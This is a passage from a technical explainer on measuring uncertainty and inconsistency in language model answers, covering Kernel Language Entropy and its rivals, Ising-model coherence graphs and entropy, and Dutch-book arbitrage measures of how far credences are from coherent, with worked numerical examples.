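| Answer 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the heat kernel, the diagonal entries for answers 1 and 2 are both (1 + e^(−2t))/2, and the off-diagonal entry between them is (1 − e^(−2t))/2. Dividing the off-diagonal entry by the diagonal entry gives their similarity, tanh t, which rises from 0 towards 1 as t grows. The eigenvalues of the final matrix are (1 + tanh t)/3, (1 − tanh t)/3 and 1/3.

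| t | Eigenvalues | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 nats |
| 0.3 | 0.430, 0.236, 0.333 | 1.07 nats |
| 1 | 0.587, 0.079, 0.333 | 0.88 nats |
| very large | 0.667, 0, 0.333 | 0.64 nats |

At t = 0 no heat has moved, and the three answers count as entirely different. As t grows, the two linked answers merge, and the entropy falls to the semantic entropy of one group of two answers and one group of one.

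### A setting that nobody observes

The answers are the same in every row of this table, so the difference between 1.10 and 0.64 nats comes entirely from t. The language model does not determine t. Nikitin and colleagues chose it by adding links to artificial graphs, plotting how the entropy fell, and avoiding values at which it reached zero too soon. This method rules out extreme values but leaves a range of acceptable ones. Their default is 0.3, and in their tests the default settings worked about as well as settings tuned on questions with known answers.

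If t only stretched or shrank the scores, the choice would matter little, because the ranking of the questions would stay the same. But it can change the ranking. Suppose a model gives three answers to each of two questions about when someone died:

- To the first question, it answers "1901" twice, in different words, and "1902" once.
- To the second question, it answers "in winter", "1901" and "1902". The first of these is neutral towards both years, and the two years contradict each other.

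At t = 0.3, the first question scores 1.00 nats and the second 1.04, so the second looks slightly more uncertain. At t = 2, the scores are 0.64 and 0.37, so the first looks more uncertain. In the second graph, heat passes between the contradictory years through "in winter". As t increases, the score of any connected graph approaches zero, even if the graph contains contradictions.

The scores also depend on the number of samples. At the default setting, three paraphrases of the same answer have an entropy of 0.73 nats, while ten have 0.15. Semantic entropy would be zero in both cases.

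A cutoff chosen to block doubtful answers may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set cutoffs on school mathematics problems to catch a target share of the wrong answers, then applied them to trivia. With Llama-3-8B, Kernel Language Entropy missed its targets by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for semantic entropy. With GPT-4o-mini, the average misses were 12 and 5 points. When the cutoffs came from other trivia questions, both measures missed by less than 8 points on either model.

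### Does the graph catch more errors?

Nikitin and colleagues compared the measures on 12 models and five question sets. Kernel Language Entropy did better than semantic entropy in most of the 60 combinations. The improvement was clear for models trained to follow instructions and marginal for the others. The best variant of Kernel Language Entropy needed only the text of the answers, like the count version of semantic entropy.

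Three later papers retested both measures while introducing rivals: *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026), *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026), and *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027). The table gives the mean AUROC over each paper's question sets.

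| Paper | Models | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikitin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Nikitin and colleagues | Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Sankalpana and colleagues | Six models with 7 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Li and Du | Four models with 1 to 12 billion | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Dong and colleagues | Eight models with 7 to 32 billion | 0.75 | 0.77 |

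Two of the three later papers also found that Kernel Language Entropy beats semantic entropy, but by one to three points, compared with four to nine points for the two largest models in the original paper. In the tests by Sankalpana and colleagues, Kernel Language Entropy did better in only six of 30 combinations. None of the later papers used a model as large as those two, so the bigger gains could still be real for models of that size.

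Li and Du also tested a much simpler graph measure, based on how strongly each answer is linked to the others, without a heat kernel or entropy. It beat Kernel Language Entropy on three of their four models, so the more elaborate mathematics may not be what helps.

Their own method uses softer groups, in which an answer can belong to several at once, and replaces the von Neumann entropy with Rényi entropy, whose adjustable order α controls how much the large eigenvalues count. At α = 2, Rényi entropy is −ln(λ₁² + λ₂² + …), which gives 0.77 nats instead of 0.88 for the three-answer example at t = 1. The method's mean AUROC was 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than that of semantic entropy, depending on the model. On the smallest model, the gain depended on α. Semantic entropy scored 80.1%, while the method scored 80.9% at α = 2 and 79.6% at α close to 1, which corresponds to the von Neumann entropy.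 Li and Du picked α = 2 after seeing these results.

### Similarity is not agreement

The entailment model has to process every pair of answers, which is slow. Sankalpana and colleagues replaced it with embeddings, which need computing only once per answer. The link between two answers has weight exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their embeddings and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The rest of the calculation follows Kernel Language Entropy. The mean AUROC was 0.793, practically equal to the 0.792 of semantic entropy.

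The new setting σ mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the mean AUROC from 0.794 to 0.769. The researchers chose 0.1 because it gave the best results on the same question sets used for the comparison, so an examiner without correct answers could not have chosen it this way.

Embeddings also have a more basic flaw. Answers that differ in a single figure get almost the same embedding, even when they contradict each other. This probably affected the tests by Pawar and colleagues. As expected, the method of Sankalpana and colleagues did worse than semantic entropy on school arithmetic for all six models. Li and Du varied the mixture of embeddings and entailment scores in their links. An equal mixture worked best, with a mean AUROC of 80.9% on their smallest model. Entailment almost alone reached 80.4%, and embeddings almost alone reached 79.4%,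 which is below semantic entropy.

The flaw is clearest in computer programs. A function that finds the largest number in a list can differ from one that finds the smallest by a single comparison sign. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows that embeddings place such programs close together even though they do opposite things. Its method instead has a language model write 100 programs for each task and runs them on up to 20 test inputs. The similarity of two programs is the share of inputs on which they return the same value or fail with the same type of error. These shares go directly into the von Neumann formula, without a heat kernel or a setting t. If two of three programs agree on 15 of 20 inputs and the third never agrees with either, the eigenvalues are 1.75/3, 0.25/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.89 nats.

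Across eight models and four kinds of programming task, the strongest rank correlation between this score and correctness was −0.98, where −1 would mean that higher uncertainty always went with lower correctness. The method did better than two versions of semantic entropy, one that groups programs by wording and one by embeddings. Ren and colleagues did not compare it with ordinary entropy over groups of programs that behave alike, so the improvement may come from running the code rather than from the graph. Also, two programs that agree on all 20 inputs may still behave differently on others.

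Another variant builds the graph within a single answer. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) links the tokens that a model might write next at a given point. For example, "699" and "499" contradict each other as candidates for completing a price, whereas choosing between "an" and "the" affects only the wording. To tell these cases apart quickly, the method counts which tokens appear next to each candidate in Wikipedia. Candidates that share many of these adjacent tokens can replace each other in a sentence, so the method treats them as contradictory and gives them a weak link.

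Dentan and colleagues compared the method with others that score single claims within an answer, but not with semantic entropy. It came second overall and was at least 8.2 times faster than the top method. It was also more precise among the claims it flagged most strongly. Until each method had caught a fifth of the false claims, an average of 78% of the claims this one flagged were false, compared with 69% for the best existing method.

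This variant also normalises the heat kernel differently, dividing the whole table by the sum of its diagonal. In the three-answer example, this would raise the limit for large t from 0.64 to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, because the pair and the single answer would count equally. The example leaves out a later step, in which the method weights the candidates by their probabilities.

### Specific and vague answers

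A similarity score is the same in both directions, but entailment often is not. An exact date entails its year, for example, but the year does not entail the date. Kernel Language Entropy adds the two directions together, so it loses the information about which answer is more specific. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the related objection that meanings often form a hierarchy, with finer distinctions inside broader ones, while Kernel Language Entropy treats all parts of the graph as if they were on one level.

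The Logical Graph Uncertainty of Dong and colleagues uses the direction of entailment between answers. It groups paraphrases as semantic entropy does, then draws an arrow from each group to every vaguer group it entails. The groups with no incoming arrows are the most specific and are called roots. Each root's total is its own share of the answers plus the shares of all the vaguer groups it entails. The method rescales these totals to add up to 1, computes their entropy, and multiplies the entropy by 1 plus the fraction of pairs of roots that contradict each other.

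Suppose six of ten answers are "1 October 1998" and four are "1998". Semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, a false alarm of the kind that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Logical Graph Uncertainty is zero because the only root receives all the answers. If instead four answers are "1998", three are "1 October 1998" and three are "9 October 1998", each of the two dates receives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. The dates contradict each other, so the method doubles the entropy to 1.39 nats. Semantic entropy is 1.09 nats in this case.

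The largest gain over semantic entropy was 7.1 points of AUROC, for a Falcon model on Google Search queries. Gains tended to be larger where more questions had answers that entailed one another. In Dong and colleagues' results, semantic entropy does better in four of 32 combinations of model and question set, by 0.004 at most, although they write that the method never does worse than semantic entropy. The method's advantage in AUROC over Kernel Language Entropy is slight, with an average rank of 1.54 compared with 1.63.

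The rule for vague answers can also hide uncertainty. If nine answers are "1998" and one is "5 March 1998", the precise date is the only root, so it receives all ten answers and the score is zero. The nine answers that give only the year provide little evidence for that particular day, so the score would give false assurance to a user who needed the day.

The measure also depends heavily on the entailment model, since one false arrow can make a rival answer count as a generalisation and remove it from the entropy. Dong and colleagues tested whether DeBERTa's judgments obey two rules of logic. If A entails B and B entails C, then A should entail C, which held in 97.0% of cases. If A contradicts B, then B should contradict A, which held in 92.8%. Both tests check only consistency, so they reveal some of the entailment model's mistakes but not those it makes consistently.

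## Entropy over a whole network of beliefs

The nodes of a similarity graph are rival answers to one question. In a coherence graph, they are different statements, such as everything a system has said about one patient, and the links show which statements fit together and which conflict. An examiner can use this graph to calculate a probability for each way of accepting some of the statements and rejecting the rest. The entropy of that distribution can serve as an inconsistency score. It is low when a few ways of sorting the statements fit the links much better than the rest, and high when many fit about equally well.

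### Energy and the Gibbs distribution

Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, build a coherence graph by judging whether each pair of statements is related and, if so, whether the two are consistent. Only related statements are linked, with a weight of +1 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Some applications allow weights in between. These weights are not probabilities, unlike the numbers in a probabilistic dependency graph.

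An assignment marks every statement as accepted (x = +1) or rejected (x = −1). Its energy is a penalty for going against the links. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions*, use this formula for voters' attitudes:

E = −(τ₁x₁ + τ₂x₂ + …) − (w₁₂x₁x₂ + w₁₃x₁x₃ + …)

The number w₁₂ is the weight of the link between statements 1 and 2. The number τ₁ is a prior leaning, which is positive if there is reason to accept statement 1 regardless of the others. A positive link lowers the energy when its two statements get the same verdict, and a negative link lowers it when they get different ones.

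The Gibbs distribution turns the energies into probabilities:

P(assignment) = exp(−βE) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−βE) over all assignments, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the parameter β is 0, every assignment is equally probable. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the assignments with the lowest energy.

Physicists developed this model, the Ising model, in the 1920s to explain magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of mathematical models of opinion, notes that the Gibbs distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given average energy. Using this distribution therefore assumes nothing about the assignments beyond that average.

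### Three statements, worked through

Three statements with no prior leanings have eight possible assignments. If β = 1 and every pair has a link of +1, accepting all three statements or rejecting all three has an energy of −3, and each of the six mixed assignments has an energy of +1. Then Z = 2 × e³ + 6 × e⁻¹ = 42.38. Each uniform assignment has a probability of 0.474, each mixed one has 0.0087, and the entropy is 0.955 nats. The table compares this case with three statements that all conflict and three that have no links.

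| Links | Energy of the 2 uniform assignments | Energy of the 6 mixed assignments | Entropy at β = 1 | Entropy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual support (+1) | −3 | +1 | 0.955 nats | 2.063 nats |
| Mutual conflict (−1) | +3 | −1 | 1.822 nats | 2.066 nats |
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.079 nats | 2.079 nats |

Statements that conflict score worse than statements that support each other, as they should, but unlinked statements score worst, with the maximum entropy of ln 8. Three facts about Canberra, the boiling point of water and the children of J. S. Bach do not conflict, yet they score as less consistent than three statements that contradict each other. Entropy counts a lack of connection as disorder because a link of either sign makes some assignments less probable than others, whereas without links all eight are equally probable.

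Each unrelated statement adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, to the entropy. Adding two of them to the three supporting statements raises the entropy from 0.955 to 2.34 nats, which is more than the entropy of the three contradictory statements. Dividing by the largest possible entropy would correct for the size of the network, but unrelated statements would still get the worst possible score.

The last column shows how much the results depend on β. At β = 0.1, the entropies for support and conflict differ by only 0.004 nats. Data cannot determine the right value of β, because β multiplies every weight and leaning in the formula. Doubling β and halving the weights and leanings leaves every probability unchanged. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) makes this point about Ising models in psychology, where β scales the entropy but cannot be estimated separately from the weights. If an examiner fixes the weights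 at +1 and −1 by convention, the choice of β is also a convention.

### Contradictions that the entropy misses

The entropy of the three supporting statements never falls below 0.693 nats, however large β becomes, because the links make accepting all three exactly as probable as rejecting all three. Prior leanings can make one more probable than the other, but they can also hide a contradiction. Suppose that all three statements conflict and that each has the same leaning τ towards acceptance, with β = 1.

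| Leaning τ | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.822 nats |
| 2 | 1.454 nats |
| 5 | 0.052 nats |
| 10 | less than 0.00001 nats |

With a leaning of 10, nearly all the probability is on accepting all three statements, which goes against every link. So a system that firmly believes three contradictory statements would get an almost perfect score.

The entropy also does not reflect conflicts that are easy to resolve. *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* (Huntsman, 2025) gives the example of someone who says that an object is hot, that it is bright, and that it is cold and dark. The first two statements are consistent with each other, and both conflict with the third. Accepting the first two and rejecting the third satisfies all three links, and so does the reverse. Even if the system has asserted all three statements, the entropy at β = 1 is 0.955 nats, the same as for three statements in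 full agreement.

Counting violated links avoids some of these problems. If a system asserts every statement, it violates no links when the statements support each other or are unrelated, two in the case of the hot, bright object, and three when all of them conflict. This count needs no β, and strong convictions do not reduce it.

Neither measure can detect a contradiction that takes three statements to produce. Any two of the statements "Ann is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cal" and "Cal is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three cannot. A graph that rates each pair as consistent would give these statements 0.955 nats and no violated links. Huntsman and Thomas acknowledge that ordinary coherence graphs have no natural way to represent such cases. They suggest also rating how consistent a third statement is with two others taken together, which requires many more judgments.

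### Where the idea came from

Social psychologists had already used the Gibbs distribution to describe inconsistency in people. *The Attitudinal Entropy (AE) Framework as a General Theory of Individual Attitudes* (2018), by Jonas Dalege and three colleagues, represents an attitude as an Ising network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours. A voter's attitude to a candidate, for example, might include the belief that the candidate is honest and a feeling of hope. In this framework, inconsistent and unstable attitudes are both signs of high entropy, and people reduce their entropy by thinking about the subject, because attention raises β in the formula.

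Orr, Teti and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Note*, place this framework in an older family of models in which beliefs influence each other until the network reaches a stable state. They recall a mathematical result for a simple network with one stable pattern. If more than half the nodes match the pattern, the network will probably restore the rest, so a change to a single belief has almost no lasting effect. This holds whether or not the pattern is true, so a network with low entropy may simply be one that resists correction.

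A related tradition counts unstable triads of beliefs. *Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity* (Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn, 2016) models beliefs as the links in a network of concepts. For example, Alice loves soccer, and her favourite team, the Eagles, faces charges of match fixing. She associates the Eagles with both soccer (+1) and match fixing (+1), but considers match fixing opposed to soccer (−1). The product of the three signs is −1, so the triad is unstable. She can stabilize it by changing the sign of any one belief, for instance by deciding that the charges are false. The energy of the whole network is minus the average product over all triads, so it ranges from −1 for complete coherence to +1 for complete incoherence.

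The same product explains the entropies above. The entropy is 0.955 nats when the product is +1 (three positive links, or one positive and two negative) and 1.822 nats when it is −1 (three negative links, or one negative and two positive). For larger networks, Nikooroo and Engel (2025), in *Belief Graphs with Reasoning Zones*, use a test that needs neither entropy nor β. A program tries to give each statement one of two colours so that statements that support each other match and statements that conflict differ. If it fails, no assignment can satisfy all the links. Unrelated statements pass this test easily, but so do the statements that an object is hot, bright, cold and dark.

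### Does attitudinal entropy describe people?

Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues tested the network model on surveys of almost 17,000 Americans about presidential candidates from 1980 to 2012. They estimated 20 attitude networks and found that the more tightly connected a network was, the better the attitude predicted the vote. A network's average path length, which is shorter when connections are stronger, had a correlation of −0.95 with the attitude's influence on the vote. However, the links in these networks were correlations across many respondents, so they show which beliefs tend to occur in the same people, which may not be how beliefs are connected in any one person's mind.

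In *An Analysis of the Scientific Status and Limitations*, Van Dessel, De Houwer and colleagues criticize the framework's use of entropy. They distinguish Boltzmann entropy, which describes how consistent the elements of a single state are, from Gibbs entropy, which describes how consistent different states are with one another. Someone who firmly believes three contradictory statements has a stable state with low Gibbs entropy, even though the state itself is inconsistent.

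They also object that the nodes can only be on or off and have no content, so it is hard to see what makes two of them consistent. In one experiment they cite, people who had learned many good things about a man named Bob still judged him negatively after learning a single fact, such as that he was a child molester. They also tested two of the framework's predictions on existing data about 190 pairs of concepts. As predicted, a test of automatic attitudes gave more internally consistent results for topics that people thought about often, although frequency explained only 5 to 6% of the differences in consistency. The other prediction was that people's considered feelings would be more extreme than their gut feelings, but the data showed a very small effect in the opposite direction.

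Later work by Dalege measures contradiction separately from attention. Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, measure a person's dissonance with an energy formula. For each pair of linked beliefs, they multiply the strength of the link by the distance between the person's two ratings, which run from −1 to 1. If the link has a strength of 0.5 and the person rates "vaccines are effective" at 0.8 and "scientists think vaccines are safe" at −0.4, the pair contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. They followed 979 Americans and found that high dissonance about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines predicted later changes of belief.

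*Networks of beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) explicitly separates contradiction from attention to it. Energy represents potential dissonance, which is the contradiction itself, and temperature (the inverse of β) represents attention. People feel discomfort only when they attend to a contradiction. An examiner of an AI system wants to find contradictions whether or not anything draws attention to them, so the energy of the statements the system actually asserts is the more useful of the two. *The Learning Ising Attitude Model (LIAM)* lets the links change with experience. In its simulations, attention and learning together reshape the links until they are balanced, which lowers the entropy. If a language model judges the links between its own statements, it could likewise improve its score by changing those judgments, without giving up any of the statements.

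### Graphs drawn by language models

Until recently, researchers almost always drew coherence graphs by hand. Huntsman has a language model draw them instead, then uses an ordinary algorithm to decide which statements to accept. This procedure is called coherence-driven inference.

The prompt contains a numbered list of statements, with instructions to find the pairs that are substantively related and rate the consistency of each pair from 0 to 10. A program then rescales the ratings to run from −1 to 1. The prompt repeats several times that the model should ignore whether the statements are true, but it also includes an instruction to give 0 to a pair with one true and one false statement. If the model followed that instruction, its ratings would depend on which statements it believes are true as well as on how the statements fit together.

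The ratings vary between runs, so Huntsman usually collects 15 graphs and takes the median weight of each link. This removes much of the random variation, but not mistakes that the model makes in most runs.

The algorithm then looks for the maximum cut, the division of the statements into two sides that has the highest coherence. A cut's coherence is minus the sum of the weights of the links that cross it. In the example of the object, the cut that separates "cold and dark" from the other two statements crosses two links of −1, so its coherence is 2. Separating "bright" from the others crosses one link of +1 and one of −1, for a coherence of 0. When there are no prior leanings, the maximum cut is also the assignment with the lowest energy. Finding it becomes very hard as graphs grow, but the largest graph that Huntsman and Thomas tested has 23 statements and therefore only about 4.2 million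 cuts, few enough for an exact solution.

A maximum cut does not show which side to accept, so the examiner has to treat some statements as established. In one example, the established facts are that Bob refuses to fix things and complains when asked, and that Dave behaves much like Bob. The best cut rejects the hypotheses that Dave will fix the WiFi and that he will not complain.

*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) applied the method to the meeting of Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy at the White House on 28 February 2025. Six of the statements concerned how to end the war in Ukraine, including that a ceasefire should come first and that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless. The best cut put three statements on each side and had a coherence of 1.5, compared with 0 for accepting all six and −5 for the worst cut.

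Huntsman does not calculate the entropy of this graph, but the published scores determine every link. If the examiner accepts the statement about Russia's record of occupation and broken agreements, 32 assignments remain. At β = 1 their entropy is 0.96 nats, out of a maximum of 3.47, and the best assignment has a probability of 76%. The graph therefore scores fairly well even though it records a public quarrel, because one way of settling the quarrel is much more probable than the others. At β = 0.1 the entropy is 3.41 nats, and the best assignment hardly stands out.

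### How Huntsman sets β

Huntsman uses the Gibbs distribution to average over several good cuts instead of relying on the best one. To set β, he counts how many of the N cuts meet a coherence threshold and calls this number K. He then chooses β so that these K cuts have a total probability of 1 − K/N. His text says the energy is the coherence of a cut, but the weights he reports rise with coherence, so the energy must be minus the coherence.

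The object that is hot, bright, and both cold and dark has four cuts, with coherences of 2, 0, 0 and 0. If only the first counts as coherent enough, it should get a share of 3/4. This requires exp(2β) = 9, so β = 1.10, and the entropy over the four cuts is 0.84 nats.

The rule fails when most cuts are good. For example, three statements in mutual conflict have cuts with coherences of 2, 2, 2 and 0. The rule requires the three good cuts to have a total probability of only 1/4, so β must be −1.10, which favours the worst cut. The rule also gives each graph its own β, so it is better suited to averaging within one graph than to comparing the entropies of two graphs.

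### How accurate are the graphs?

Huntsman and Thomas tested language models on 76 artificial graphs with 5 to 23 statements each. They generated simple statements to match each graph, such as "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold", and asked the models to work out the links. The median share of pairs with links was 20% in half the graphs and 73% in the other half. The F1 score measures how well a model reconstructed the links, with 1 being perfect. The figures below are for the version in which the statements assigned properties with full certainty.

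| Model | Sparse graphs | Dense graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| o1-mini | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

All five models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. Still, small errors in the links can cause large errors in the entropy. If a model gives one of three supporting links the wrong sign, the entropy rises from 0.955 to 1.822 nats, the value for complete conflict. If each of the three signs had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, this kind of error would affect 24% of triangles.

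Real statements are harder to judge because they have no answer key. In 1992 the philosopher Paul Thagard drew a coherence graph of the decision facing the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Huntsman and Thomas had ChatGPT 4 rate the same 36 links and concluded that its performance was superhuman, because they considered its ratings more reasonable on the four links where it disagreed most with Thagard. One of these links joined "Track 4131 was an F-14" and "Track 4131 was taking off", which are obviously consistent. But Huntsman notes elsewhere that Thagard recognized this too, and made the link negative for technical reasons. A link can therefore mean different things in different graphs, and the comparison is weak evidence that the model judges consistency better than an expert.

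### Uncertainty about the graph itself

The entropy over assignments measures how much uncertainty a fixed graph leaves about which statements to accept. If a model draws different graphs on different attempts, it is also uncertain about the links, and a second entropy, over the graphs, measures that uncertainty. Suppose a model draws the links between three statements ten times. Seven times it finds that all three support each other, and three times it makes one particular link negative. The entropy over graphs is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61 nats. If it instead drew three negative links every time, the entropy over graphs would be zero, but the entropy over assignments would be 1.822 nats.

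The entropy over graphs is hard to estimate from repeated drawings. Even with only three options for each pair of statements (support, conflict or no link), six statements allow 3¹⁵ graphs, or about 14 million, so fifteen drawings may easily all be different. Estimating the entropy from each graph's share of the drawings would then give ln 15 = 2.71 nats, whether the drawings differed in one link or in all of them.

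Huntsman measures this spread as a distance instead, adding up the differences in link weights between the medians of smaller and larger batches of graphs. For most of the networks, the median settled with 15 graphs, but one with 18 statements needed 28. He treats slow convergence as a warning sign, although in one such case 30 graphs led to the same conclusion as 15. In another test, he collected 100 ratings for each of several pairs of statements. ChatGPT 4's ratings varied more when the relation between the statements was ambiguous, and can show no spread when two statements plainly contradict each other, so the spread carries some information about how clear a link is.

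Other proposals place a probability distribution over graphs from the start. In *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, Soru (2026) proposes, but does not test, a design for an agent whose beliefs are a distribution over knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that each link a subject to an object through a relation. For example, a security camera records a person with a box at the gate at 22:04, and the agent must weigh graphs in which the visitor's goal is a delivery, a social call or a theft. The entropy over these graphs could be high even if each one were free of contradictions, because the agent would not know who was at the gate.

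The same applies to causal graphs, whose arrows show what influences what. A model that gives equal probability to "poor sleep causes low mood" and "low mood causes poor sleep" has an entropy of 0.69 nats over the two graphs. New evidence about sleep and mood could lower this entropy, but a contradiction within a single graph would remain no matter how certain the model became of that graph.

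## Distance from coherent probabilities, measured by guaranteed betting losses

An examiner who knows a system's credences in several related events can measure how far they depart from the rules of probability. A common measure treats each credence as the price of a hypothetical bet and calculates the largest profit a gambler could be certain of making against the system. The profit is zero if the credences are coherent and grows as they move away from coherence.

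The examiner must know how the events are logically related. The measure can then detect contradictions among three or more statements, which a coherence graph can miss if it rates only pairs.

### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a system gives an event a credence of p. A gambler can buy from the system or sell to it, at price p, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The gambler can also trade fractions of a ticket at the same rate. A Dutch book is a combination of such trades that makes the gambler a profit however the events turn out. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a finite list of credences allows a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent.

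Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that the equivalence holds in both directions. If no Dutch book exists, some probability distribution fits all the credences, so no other test of the same numbers could show that they break the rules of probability. Passing separate checks of a few rules, as in the work of Paleka and colleagues, doesn't guarantee that such a distribution exists.

### The coherent set

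*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) uses the weather to show which credences are coherent. Its three events are that it will be warm, that it will rain, and that it will do both. There are four possible worlds, and in each one every event is either true (1) or false (0).

| Possible world | Warm | Rainy | Warm and rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
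| Warm and dry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold and rainy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cold and dry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probability distribution gives each world a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The credence in an event is the weighted average of its column, so the coherent set is the set of all weighted averages of the four rows. Plotted as points in space, the rows are the corners of a tetrahedron, and the coherent set is the solid tetrahedron.

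Each face of the tetrahedron corresponds to a rule that coherent credences must obey. The credence in "warm and rainy" must not be negative, exceed the credence in "warm", or exceed the credence in "rainy". The fourth rule is that the credences in "warm" and "rainy" must not add up to more than 1 plus the credence in "warm and rainy". Credences of 0.7 in "warm", 0.6 in "rainy" and 0.2 in "warm and rainy" obey the first three rules but break the fourth, because 0.7 + 0.6 is more than 1 + 0.2.

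The same method works for the statements "Ann is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cal" and "Cal is taller than Ann". If all three people have different heights, either one or two of the statements are true, so coherent credences must add up to between 1 and 2. A system that gives each statement a credence of 0.9 has a total of 2.7. A gambler can sell it a third of a ticket on each statement for 0.9 in all, pay out at most two thirds, and keep at least 0.233.

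### The largest guaranteed profit

A gambler who doubles every stake also doubles the profit, so the profit from a Dutch book means little unless something limits the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test for this reason. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead cap the total stake at 1. The gambler chooses stakes b₁, b₂ and so on, positive for buying and negative for selling, whose sizes add up to at most 1. In any given world, the profit is

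b₁(x₁ − p₁) + b₂(x₂ − p₂) + …,

where p₁ is the credence in event 1, and x₁ is 1 if the event happens in that world and 0 if it does not. The gambler picks the stakes that make the profit in the worst world as large as possible. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Andrews and Sarkar call the result the arbitrage profit. For bets placed at different times, *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) uses another scale, the largest share of starting wealth that a gambler could take for certain.

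In one example from their experiments, a model gave a credence of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock the next day, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two credences add up to only 0.7833. A gambler can buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two events for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the third for 0.2722. If the stock moves only a little, one of the bought tickets pays exactly what the gambler owes on the sold one, and if it moves a lot, none of the tickets pays, so the gambler keeps the difference of 0.0111 either way.

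The arbitrage profit also measures how far the credences are from being coherent. Raising the first two credences by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent, and any other correction would have to change at least one credence by 0.0111 or more. In general, the arbitrage profit is the smallest number d such that changing each credence by at most d can make the whole set coherent.

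To prove that the guaranteed profit is at most d, suppose such a coherent set exists, and average the gambler's profit over the probability distribution behind it. Each stake contributes at most its size times d, so the average is at most d. A profit that the gambler makes in every world cannot exceed the average, so it is also at most d. The minimax theorem from game theory then shows that some combination of bets achieves a guaranteed profit of exactly d. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a similar proof and credits the result to earlier work, including papers by Schervish and colleagues (2002) and by De Bona and Finger (2015).

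For a statement and its negation, the arbitrage profit is half the gap between the sum of the credences and 1. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain give a profit of 0.1. Credences of 0.99 in both give 0.49, just below the maximum of 0.5. For the three stock events, the profit is a third of the gap, so the same gap gives a smaller profit when it involves more statements.

The measure also depends only on the best available Dutch book. If an examiner combines two unrelated groups of questions, the profit is the larger of the two separate profits rather than their sum. A system with one bad pair of credences can therefore score the same as one with a hundred equally bad pairs. Adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it, so scores are comparable only when the questions are the same.

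### Distances that add up every correction

Hess and Levine measure the total correction instead of the largest one. They look for the coherent credences p that are closest to the stated credences q, adding up a separate distance for each event. They discuss three distances in particular:

- **Squared distance:** (p − q)².
- **Binary relative entropy:** p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This is the relative entropy D(p‖q) for the two outcomes "the event happens" and "it does not".
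- **Reversed binary relative entropy:** the same formula with p and q swapped.

The table compares two pairs of credences in a statement and its negation. Each pair adds up to 1.2.

| Measure | Credences 0.60 and 0.60 | Credences 0.99 and 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Squared distance | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Binary relative entropy | 0.041 nats | 0.145 nats |
| Reversed binary relative entropy | 0.040 nats | 0.123 nats |

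The first two measures give both pairs the same score. The other two penalize the second pair more because they are sensitive to errors near 0 and 1, where a small change in a credence can greatly change the odds. For credences of 1 in both a statement and its negation, binary relative entropy is infinite, while the reversed version is 1.39 nats.

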